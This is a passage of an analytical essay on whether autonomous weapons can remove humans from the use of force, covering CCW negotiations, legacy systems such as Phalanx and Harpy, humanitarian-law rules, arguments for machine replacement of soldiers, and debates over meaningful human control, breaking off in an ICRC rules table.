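# Whether autonomous weapons can remove humans from the use of force

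## What it means to take humans out of the use of force

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits this description. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and traces treaty limits on them to 1907. Since 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down missiles on their own. Newer systems operate in more places and attack more kinds of target, and reports from Libya and Ukraine describe drones that attacked soldiers no person had selected.

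Governments debate autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the treaty agreed on a description that covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record that "capable" refers to what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would then seem to count even when its crew fires every missile by hand. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)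 that the wording may also cover sensors and analysis software that merely could feed a targeting process, and that it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

The description is not yet binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November talks ended without a firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

### Three removals

"Taking humans out" of the use of force can mean three things, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons goes wrong by confusing them. A machine can take a person out of danger by taking a soldier's place. It can take a person out of the decision to attack by selecting the target itself. Or its designers can exclude people as targets by building it to attack only missiles, vehicles or other weapons.

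A machine gun on a small tracked vehicle, steered by camera from a few kilometres away, is a remote-controlled weapon. Its operator is out of danger, but she still studies the picture and decides when to pull the trigger. John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's Naval Surface Warfare Center, argued in a 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, that keeping a person in charge of weapons release leaves an operator "welded" to each armed machine, which makes it uneconomical to use such machines in large numbers. Sparing soldiers from danger therefore does not reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. To need fewer, the army has to take people out of the decision to fire as well, and that requires a separate argument.

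A weapon can also remove people from the decision to fire without removing them from danger. A warship's anti-missile gun can fire without a sailor deciding to, but the sailors are still aboard the ship under attack.

Excluding people as targets does not necessarily prevent their deaths. Military lawyers distinguish anti-materiel weapons, which their users direct at objects, from anti-personnel weapons, which they direct at people. An anti-missile gun is anti-materiel, and nobody is inside the missile it attacks. A mine that attacks submarines is also anti-materiel, but a submarine has a crew, for whom the distinction makes little difference. Canning describes both as weapons that aim at the bow or the arrow and not at the archer, and he grants that people may still die as a secondary consequence. Restricting machines to attacking objects reduces deaths only if the objects are empty or the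 people in or behind them have a chance to leave.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into stages. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) lists the stages for fast-moving situations as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. This means someone or something has to find an object, identify it, keep track of it, decide to attack it, fire, and then look at what happened.

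The human role is usually described in terms of a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only stop one, and a human out of the loop can do neither once the weapon is active. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch set out these terms in a 2012 report on what it called killer robots. The table below applies them to the six steps.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
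|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Points the sensors, or watches what they pick up | Sets the search area and watches the machine search it | Sets the search area before activation |
| Identify | Judges what the object is, perhaps from a machine's suggestion | Approves a target profile beforehand and may see each match on a screen | Approves a target profile beforehand |
| Track | Often leaves this to the machine | Leaves this to the machine | Leaves this to the machine |
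| Decide | Approves this attack on this target | Can veto, and silence counts as consent | Has already decided, by activating the weapon |
| Fire | Fires, or gives the command | Lets the machine fire, or stops it | Has no part |
| Assess | Looks at the result and chooses whether to strike again | Can halt a second shot that the machine would otherwise take | Learns the result later, if at all |

The target profile in the table is the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank or the radio signature of a radar.

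The decision row matters most. With a human in the loop, an attack happens only if a person acts, while with a human on the loop, it happens unless a person acts. Distraction, a jammed radio link or a shortage of time will therefore prevent an attack in the first case and allow it in the second. This is why Human Rights Watch called some supervised weapons "fully autonomous" when the supervision was too limited to be meaningful. The United States draws its line elsewhere. In a briefing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) noted that the US directive on autonomy uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with a human on the loop as well as for those with none. The definition at the head of this section does the same.

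The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes many automated systems, including missiles that steer themselves to a target their operator chose and software that recommends targets to a human. According to the chair of the expert group, soldiers select the target themselves when they pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, but the weapon is autonomous if they name only a category, such as "tanks in this valley", and the weapon selects which objects to hit.

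Even then, humans have done a good deal of the work. One example is the Harpy, a drone that Israel Aerospace Industries builds to crash into radars. An operator can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. People classed hostile radars as lawful targets, compiled the library and set how confident a match must be. The machine gathers the information, tests the match and picks which radar to attack. Sari argues that debating whether "the machine" or "the human" selects the target overlooks this division of tasks, and that it is more useful to ask which tasks people finish before activation and which they hand over.

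### Older weapons that fire on their own

Autonomy in this sense is a function that engineers can add to a gun, a ship or an aircraft, and that a crew can often switch on and off. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) make this point in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, before turning to newer systems. Four older systems support it.

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun on US warships, a last defence against missiles. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires, assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire, all from one mounting. The ship's crew chooses when to put the gun in this automatic mode and can take it out again.

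The Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system in service since 1984, can run in a completely automatic mode. Canning's description of it comes from a popular-science website rather than a technical source. The mode is useful because the crew has so little time to react. The radar may lock on to an incoming missile fifty miles away. At five times the speed of sound, the missile covers about a mile each second, so the crew has less than a minute to respond and sees only a symbol on a screen.

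The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy had from 1979 to 2000, worked more slowly and with less supervision. It lay in the water and did not respond to surface ships, but when it detected the sound of a submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on that sound. Nobody approved the shot, but people had decided where and when to lay the mine, possibly long before any submarine came by.

All three of these attack objects. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the border with North Korea, is different because it watches for people. The South Korean government began funding it in 2003 with the stated aim of handing guard duty from soldiers to robots, which takes soldiers out of danger. The gun has a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and a light machine gun. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, asks for an access code by voice, and can respond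 to a wrong answer with an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. Sources disagree about whether it also takes soldiers out of the decision to fire. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode beside the manual one, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. The two versions would look the same from the outside, but the difference determines whether the gun falls under the September 2026 wording, which is based on what a system is capable of.

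The anti-missile systems drew far fewer objections than recent drones have. Kayser and Pletsch attribute this to the weapon's fixed position (on a ship, it moves with its crew), a user who is beside it and sees when conditions change, and a simple target profile of projectiles in the sky. The ICRC adds that armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

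Land mines also stay in one place and have a very simple target profile, but they have no supervisor, and their profile, a weight on a pressure plate, fits a farmer as well as a soldier. In 1997 most states concluded that fences, warnings and time limits could not fix these problems, and banned mines that a person sets off. The ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines. So a simple trigger and a fixed position are not enough to make an autonomous weapon acceptable. It also matters a great deal what else might set the weapon off and whether anyone is watching.

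### The rules every attack has to meet

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how people fight, whatever weapons they use. Five of its rules come up repeatedly in the debate over autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. How hard this is for a machine depends heavily on the target. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, the ICRC observes, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

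A fighter who has surrendered, or who is defenceless because he is wounded or unconscious, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. This status can change within seconds. To a sensor, the movements of a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and shoot.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose one radar stands on an empty hillside and another of the same model stands on the roof of an apartment block. Both are lawful targets and match the same profile. Destroying the one on the roof may still be illegal because of the families living below. The same strike may be illegal at night but lawful after an evacuation.

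Precautions in attack are the practical steps that attackers must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the less harmful weapon, giving warning, and calling off the attack if the facts change. In Sari's example of checking a target, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objects must still establish whether the particular object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

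The last of the five applies long before any battle. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review each new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States does so under its defence policy. According to Canning, its lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at lawful targets, and whether a treaty or domestic law prohibits it. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if its software keeps learning after approval and begins to select different targets.

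The ICRC and Sari agree that these duties fall on people, but disagree about when people can carry them out. In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, will be lawful. The ICRC's legal case for tight limits on targets, area and duration is that nobody could be sure of this without them. Sari replies that the law requires attackers to verify the specific object they are about to hit, and at activation there is no specific object yet, so some of the checking has to happen later, when only the machine is there to do it. He argues that if the law reserved every legal judgment to humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

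Sari seems to have the stronger argument on verification, since the Harpy confirms its own target and few people consider it illegal for that reason. His argument is much less successful on proportionality, because he accepts that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. A weapon would therefore have to either refer the question to a human, which would slow it down, or break off its attack whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which would happen constantly in a city and make the weapon less useful.

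### Four positions

Almost every government says it favours human control, so the phrase does little to distinguish their positions. In a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate says that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asks for negotiations on a protocol. Russia's delegate also endorses human control but wants each state to choose its form and sees no convincing case for new prohibitions. ThePrint reports that the United States likewise considers existing law sufficient.

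Four positions on how far the three removals should go underlie the diplomacy. The first is to replace soldiers with machines in combat so that people need not be in danger, and to let the machines select targets where a human would be too slow or out of contact. The second is to require human control over attacks, so that a person who understands the situation governs the use of force even when no soldier is at risk. The third is to keep humans responsible for whatever their weapons do, but let the amount of control vary with the weapon and the mission. The fourth, Canning's, is to let machines attack weapons on their own and disarm the people holding them, but leave any decision to attack a person to a human.

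## The case for replacing soldiers with machines

People who want machines to replace soldiers often propose both taking soldiers out of danger and taking them out of the decision to attack. The moral argument for getting soldiers out of danger is simple and hard to reject, but taking them out of the decision needs other premises, mostly about how badly people behave in combat and how slowly they react.

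### The duty to spare soldiers needless risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, defended armed drones with remote pilots in an article called *Moral Predators* (2010). He relies on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. In the wording that Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reproduces, it binds anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, the person giving the order must pick a means that is just, does not leave the world worse off, and does not expose the other person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, lays out the argument in steps:

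1. When a military goal is morally justified, commanders must minimise the risk to their soldiers, as long as this sacrifices nothing of greater value.
2. Sending a drone usually puts soldiers at less risk than sending conventional forces.
3. Sending a drone usually sacrifices nothing of greater value.
4. So commanders sometimes have a duty to send the drone.

It is hard to deny that a machine should take a soldier's place in danger when it can do the same job. Jenkins compares sending the soldier anyway to a police department sending a person to defuse a bomb when it owns a bomb-disposal robot. Drone pilots suffer psychological harm, but he thinks it is surely less than what people on manned missions could suffer.

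Critics mostly attack the claim that nothing of greater value is lost. The just war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that bombing from lower altitudes would have been more precise but more dangerous for the pilots, so the pilots were safer partly because civilians faced more risk. Olsthoorn replies that a drone can remove this trade-off, because it can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft and send back detailed pictures. That seems right if a manned aircraft would otherwise fly the same mission. But he also grants that states use drones where they would not have sent a pilot, as in Pakistan and Yemen, and there the drone adds civilian deaths.

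The duty also applies only to justified acts, so it offers nothing to an army fighting an unjust war.

None of this is an argument for autonomous weapons. A drone pilot in Nevada is about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be, and giving her decision to software would not make her safer. An operator who has to stay within radio range of the front would gain more, since a weapon that needs no link would let him leave. Strawser himself defends only remote control, because he considers the principled objections to autonomous weapons strong enough to override the duty. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he insists on "a human agent involved who's morally responsible".

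### Extending the duty to guilt and trauma

Erich Riesen, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks Strawser should have taken his argument further. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), he argues that soldiers risk not only death but also psychological harm and becoming guilty of a wrongful killing, the last of which he calls moral risk. Remote pilots still face the psychological and moral risks. Riesen concludes that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as a remote-controlled one does on average, a state would have a duty to use it. He says his argument gives strong reasons to keep developing such weapons and not to ban them now, but doesn't settle whether armies should use them all things considered.

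Riesen also makes an unusual argument about guilt. Suppose a state must decide whether to bomb a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes, and both are equally likely to get it right. Riesen prefers the panel because, if the decision is wrong, eleven people share the guilt. He thinks that, as with pain, it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of guilt each than for one person to feel a hundred. If the badness of guilt grew with its square, for example, dividing one unit equally among eleven people would cut the total badness to one eleventh. In his view, an autonomous weapon works like the panel because it moves blame from young soldiers to commanders, designers, testers and regulators.

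Riesen's argument is less convincing than Strawser's. Riesen concedes that spreading blame might make a drone pilot less careful, but answers that it cannot make a machine less careful. However, it could make the people who design, test and launch the machine less careful, and the machine's performance depends on their care. Other philosophers doubt that the blame would fall on anyone. Riesen also asserts that no other feasible measure could reduce these risks as much, but does not compare autonomous weapons with shorter tours or better treatment for drone crews.

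Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on a different moral basis. They argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will. A machine that protected soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger would presumably fail their test.

### Machines that need not shoot first

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from a concern for civilians. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous weapons will never behave perfectly but could eventually behave better than human soldiers.

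Arkin's most important reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier who sees a figure with something in his hands may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can wait or move closer, and if it guesses wrong, the army loses a machine. Robots also need not have emotions such as anger and fear, which Arkin links to crimes in battle. They can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already expects, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects them to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and to combine information from more sources, faster than people can. A robot working beside soldiers could also record what they do and report crimes, and its presence alone might restrain them.

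Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, adopted much of Arkin's argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). He called autonomous weapons possibly warfare's "best humanitarian hope", and in a 2022 introduction he cited Russian war crimes in Ukraine as further evidence of how poorly humans follow the law. He also identified the argument's main weakness, which is that Arkin relies mainly on what humans have done wrong and much less on what machines have done right.

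A second weakness is that a remote-controlled robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and its operator has no more need to shoot first. Remote control therefore provides much of the benefit of autonomy while keeping humans in the decision. In partial answer, Arkin warns of "numbed killing" by remote operators who never have to face their victims. The evidence on this is mixed. Olsthoorn reports that Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain who studied British crews of the Reaper drone, concluded that the crew of a low-flying Tornado jet may be more emotionally detached from the people below than a Reaper crew is.

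Beldon's example also suggests that robots might not prevent crimes ordered by commanders. He says that people throughout the Russian command structure commissioned and committed the crimes in Ukraine. A soldier can refuse a criminal order, though many do not. A robot will carry it out unless someone has built it not to, and a government that wants atrocities is unlikely to do that.

### Arkin's ethical governor

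Arkin did try to build a robot that refuses. With funding from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues wrote a prototype of what they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If ρ is a proposed lethal action and P is the set of permissible ones, the governor passes ρ on when ρ ∈ P, and otherwise replaces it with no attack. It works in this order:

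1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. In the tests it proposed one against every enemy it identified, to give the governor something to stop.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification comes with a certainty score, and a target below the mission's threshold is off limits.
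3. It checks these statements against its prohibitions. Rules from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. The mission's own rules sit in short-term memory. One violated prohibition is enough to block the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation. Even a permissible attack goes ahead only if at least one active rule requires it.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least other harm. It then compares that harm with the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5. At 1, the prototype's table allows no collateral damage. At 5, it allows even a high level.
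6. If the attack passes every check, the weapon fires. If not, the robot holds fire and reports the reason. When a target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The team tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery were inside the kill zone, but the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

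The prototype shows that a programmer can turn some legal rules into checks that a computer applies consistently. It does not show that a robot can tell a soldier from a mourner, because the simulation supplied that information. If the sensors label a farmer as a fighter with high confidence, the governor will let the attack through. Arkin's team explicitly assumed accurate identification, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with translating the law into a form machines can reason with and making clear who is responsible.

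Whoever fills in the table in step 5 also settles the question of proportionality before the mission begins, by deciding how many bystander deaths are acceptable to destroy a convoy. Riesen would accept this, since he thinks an autonomous weapon carries out moral judgments that people have made ahead of time, and that only experience can show how reliably it does so. But the design doesn't require an autonomous weapon. The governor is a veto, and an army could fit one to a remote-controlled gun so that each shot needed approval from both a human and the machine.

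### What soldiers said in 2006

Arkin's evidence about human conduct comes largely from an anonymous US Army survey. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, a team of Army experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, and for the first time asked about ethics. Arkin lists these results among others:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
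|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |
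| Had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them, or by damaging property, without need | about 10% | about 10% |

Well over a third in both services also said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. In response, General David Petraeus wrote to the troops that adherence to their values "distinguishes us from our enemy", according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

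These numbers are troubling, but they are a poor estimate of how soldiers in general treat civilians. Officials told HuffPost that the team had chosen the units exposed to the most combat. Most of the questions concern attitudes, and an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That goes too far, since about one in ten reported mistreating someone or damaging property. Published versions of the results also differ. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian at 44%, while Arkin's figure implies up to 55%.

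Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct can improve quickly. Midway through a 15-month deployment, officers in one brigade led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers said they had needlessly damaged private property. About three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 said so. Willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so changes in the fighting may explain part of the difference. Still, a robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform soldiers who had received this training.

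The strongest predictor of misconduct in the study was how much combat a soldier had seen and how intense it was. This supports taking soldiers out of danger much more than it supports taking them out of the decision to use force, because remote operators are not in that kind of combat either.

### Judging machines against real soldiers

In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies turn Arkin's comparison into a test. They argue that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who are hot, tired, frightened and busy, but that critics compare them with an imaginary soldier who reliably follows the law. They report that misidentification by humans caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost.

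In one of Trabucco and Heller's examples, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because none wore headscarves, which the women were using to carry grass, and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers opened fire, killing one and injuring four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller connect this to laboratory experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hands. They argue that an autonomous weapon would not make that mistake merely because it was armed.

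Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines prove better at sparing civilians, an army that owned them would have a legal duty to use them under the rule on precautions in attack. In their view, a ban would then mean preferring more deaths to fewer because humans did the killing. People who believe that being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity reject this reasoning, even if machines would kill fewer civilians.

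The two authors say that nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers, and they do not claim that machines have passed such a test. They propose six research steps for each legal rule: list the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines do them now, project how machines will improve, measure how well soldiers do them, ask whether soldiers can improve too, and map the situations in which each does better. For example, to spare a parked civilian truck carrying building supplies, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that the load is not ammunition. A machine that got each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 81% of the time.

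Their evidence about machines is much thinner than their evidence about people. They cite a security system that recognises weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy, but this is little evidence of how well a machine would perform on a battlefield. They concede that machines struggle to recognise objects in dense cities and have worse judgment than humans, and they suggest limiting the weapons to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. They are also too confident that machines lack soldiers' biases, since a recognition system trained mostly on pictures of enemy vehicles might well tend to mistake other things for enemy vehicles.

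Beyond the six steps, a fair test would need to show soldiers and machines the same scenes and count both wrongful attacks and lawful targets missed, because a weapon could avoid hitting civilians by never firing. It should include trained remote operators as well as troops under fire, because remote operators are the realistic alternative to autonomous weapons. The number of attacks matters as much as the error rate. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do but its owner attacks four times as often, wrongful attacks double.

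### Speed, jamming and recruits

The military arguments for autonomous weapons bear more directly on the decision to attack. Arkin quotes a 2002 prediction that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct. This is already true in missile defence, where Beldon cites the Phalanx gun as an example. The argument is sound when the target is a missile and the attack lasts seconds, but weak for a drone that can circle a village for hours. It also conflicts with Arkin's main reason for optimism, because a robot that waits for certainty loses some of its advantage in speed.

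If an enemy jams the radio link to a remote-controlled weapon, the operator can no longer see or fire. An autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, as Riesen notes, can carry on without a link. But losing the link does not by itself require the machine to choose a target, because the operator could pick one first and let the weapon finish the attack alone. According to Trabucco and Heller, Russia has used its Lancet drone this way against preselected targets. An army needs more autonomy only if it cannot find the target before it loses the link, or if the target keeps moving out of sight.

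The argument that machines can save manpower predates these weapons. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the former US commander in Vietnam, told an audience that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine", as Olsthoorn recounts. For an army short of recruits, this argument supports autonomy as well as robots, because, as Canning points out, robots without autonomy keep operators tied to their machines. Whether saving manpower is a moral gain depends on the war, since it helps an invaded country survive but also helps an invader keep fighting after volunteers run out.

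### What the case depends on

Strawser's duty applies only where a machine can replace a person "without a significant loss of capability". Its scope therefore depends on which jobs robots can do under fire, and Ukraine's ground robots now provide the most direct evidence of that. The duty also assumes that making soldiers safer does not put civilians in more danger or lead to more wars.

The case for removing people from the decision depends on three further claims. Machines would have to recognise lawful targets, and notice when someone surrenders, at least as well as trained people looking at the same images. Commanders would have to let robots wait for better information because they are expendable, although commanders also set the thresholds for firing and may want the robots to fire sooner. Human approval would have to be too slow or too careless to be worth keeping. Tests and battlefield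 records can help assess these claims, but they cannot settle whether a machine should decide to kill a person at all, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

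## The case for requiring human control over attacks

Requiring human control over attacks limits taking people out of the decision to attack, but it still lets armies keep soldiers out of danger by using remote control. Some supporters would also prohibit any weapon from selecting a person as a target by itself. The arguments from dignity, mercy and responsibility do not depend on how accurate machines are, so if they are sound, they apply even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

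### Two forms of meaningful human control

This standard is usually called meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a version from the campaigning group Article 36, in which humans and "not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token roles. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

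The strict form of the standard requires a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, two early supporters of a ban, take this view. Kevin Jon Heller writes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that most definitions follow conditions the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014. Under these conditions, a human must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to changes, have enough time to think about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

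In its contextual form, the standard lets a weapon select targets within limits that people have set. People decide what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and then supervise it. Roorda defends a version of this and argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part in the final stage of the attack.

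The strict and contextual forms of the requirement lead to different conclusions about weapons already in service. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode fails the strict form because no sailor approves the shot. It can meet the contextual form because it attacks missiles close to one ship and the crew can switch it off. Applying the strict form to every target would therefore rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode, and more sailors might die as a result. The strict form is much more plausible as a rule for attacks on people than as a rule for all targets.

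### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked when a person counts as controlling a machine that acts without her. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man who sees a good reason to run into the street and help someone, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are someone else's.

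The two philosophers turned these tests into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing. A weapon meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change with the relevant facts and with the moral reasons of the people behind it. Suppose a commander wants an attack only if no children are near the target. The weapon then has to satisfy both of these statements:

- If children were near the target, the weapon would detect them and hold fire.
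- If no children were near the target, the weapon would not report any.

Both statements are about what would happen, so a good record in one setting is not enough to establish them. One image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with the same fault could pass every test on a training range and fail when first used in a village.

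The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible because she chose to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

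Their theory doesn't completely support either Asaro or Roorda. They think a person can control an attack without being close to it in time or space, so a human doesn't always have to approve each attack. But they doubt current procedures are enough. Before launching such a weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. Few generals could do all that without much more technical training. In 2018, the two philosophers also thought that robots deciding to attack in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition.

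Tracking and tracing are more useful for diagnosing what went wrong than for writing a treaty. Whether a weapon meets the tracking condition depends on which reasons are relevant and how reliably it must respond to them, and governments disagree about both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an illegal attack meets both conditions, so control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour.

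### Objections to the standard

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the diplomatic deadlock. Some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises it by writing part of the targeting software years before the attack. He also finds the standard too passive, because an army could meet it by installing "a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

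Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control, or at least use mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful. The user would have to be present, attentive and aware of her own biases and tiredness. The weapon's interface could help by making her confirm from a separate source that no civilians are near the target before she can approve an attack.

He is right about the vagueness, since both readings are in use and they permit very different weapons. His replacement seems no easier to enforce, because an investigator can establish whether an operator made the separate check, but not whether she paid attention during it. He also writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act", which would be a serious problem for a crew with less than a minute to stop a missile.

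Heller's more basic objection is that a person who supervises a weapon in combat is likely to trust it too much or too little, to lose concentration, and eventually to face machines too fast and numerous to follow. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose lawful targets before the battle and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They can do this slowly, with more information and less fear than they would have in combat.

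This is a stronger argument for careful testing than against human control. The engineer who tests a weapon may be calm and well rested, but the soldier who activates it may be in a trench under fire, and no one can certify in advance that a bus will not stop beside the target. An army can certify a weapon, limit where and how long it searches, and still give someone the power to stop it. The contextual form of control already allows this, so Heller's objection applies mainly to the strict form.

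### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids much of the argument over "meaningful" by listing specific rules. In the December 2025 version of its position paper, the ICRC calls for a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts all the others. The examples in the right-hand column of the table are invented.

| Proposed rule | A weapon or use that would break it |
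|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain | A drone whose software keeps learning after launch and begins to attack a new kind of vehicle |
| Ban weapons that people design or use to target humans directly | A sentry gun that selects and shoots anyone who crosses a line |
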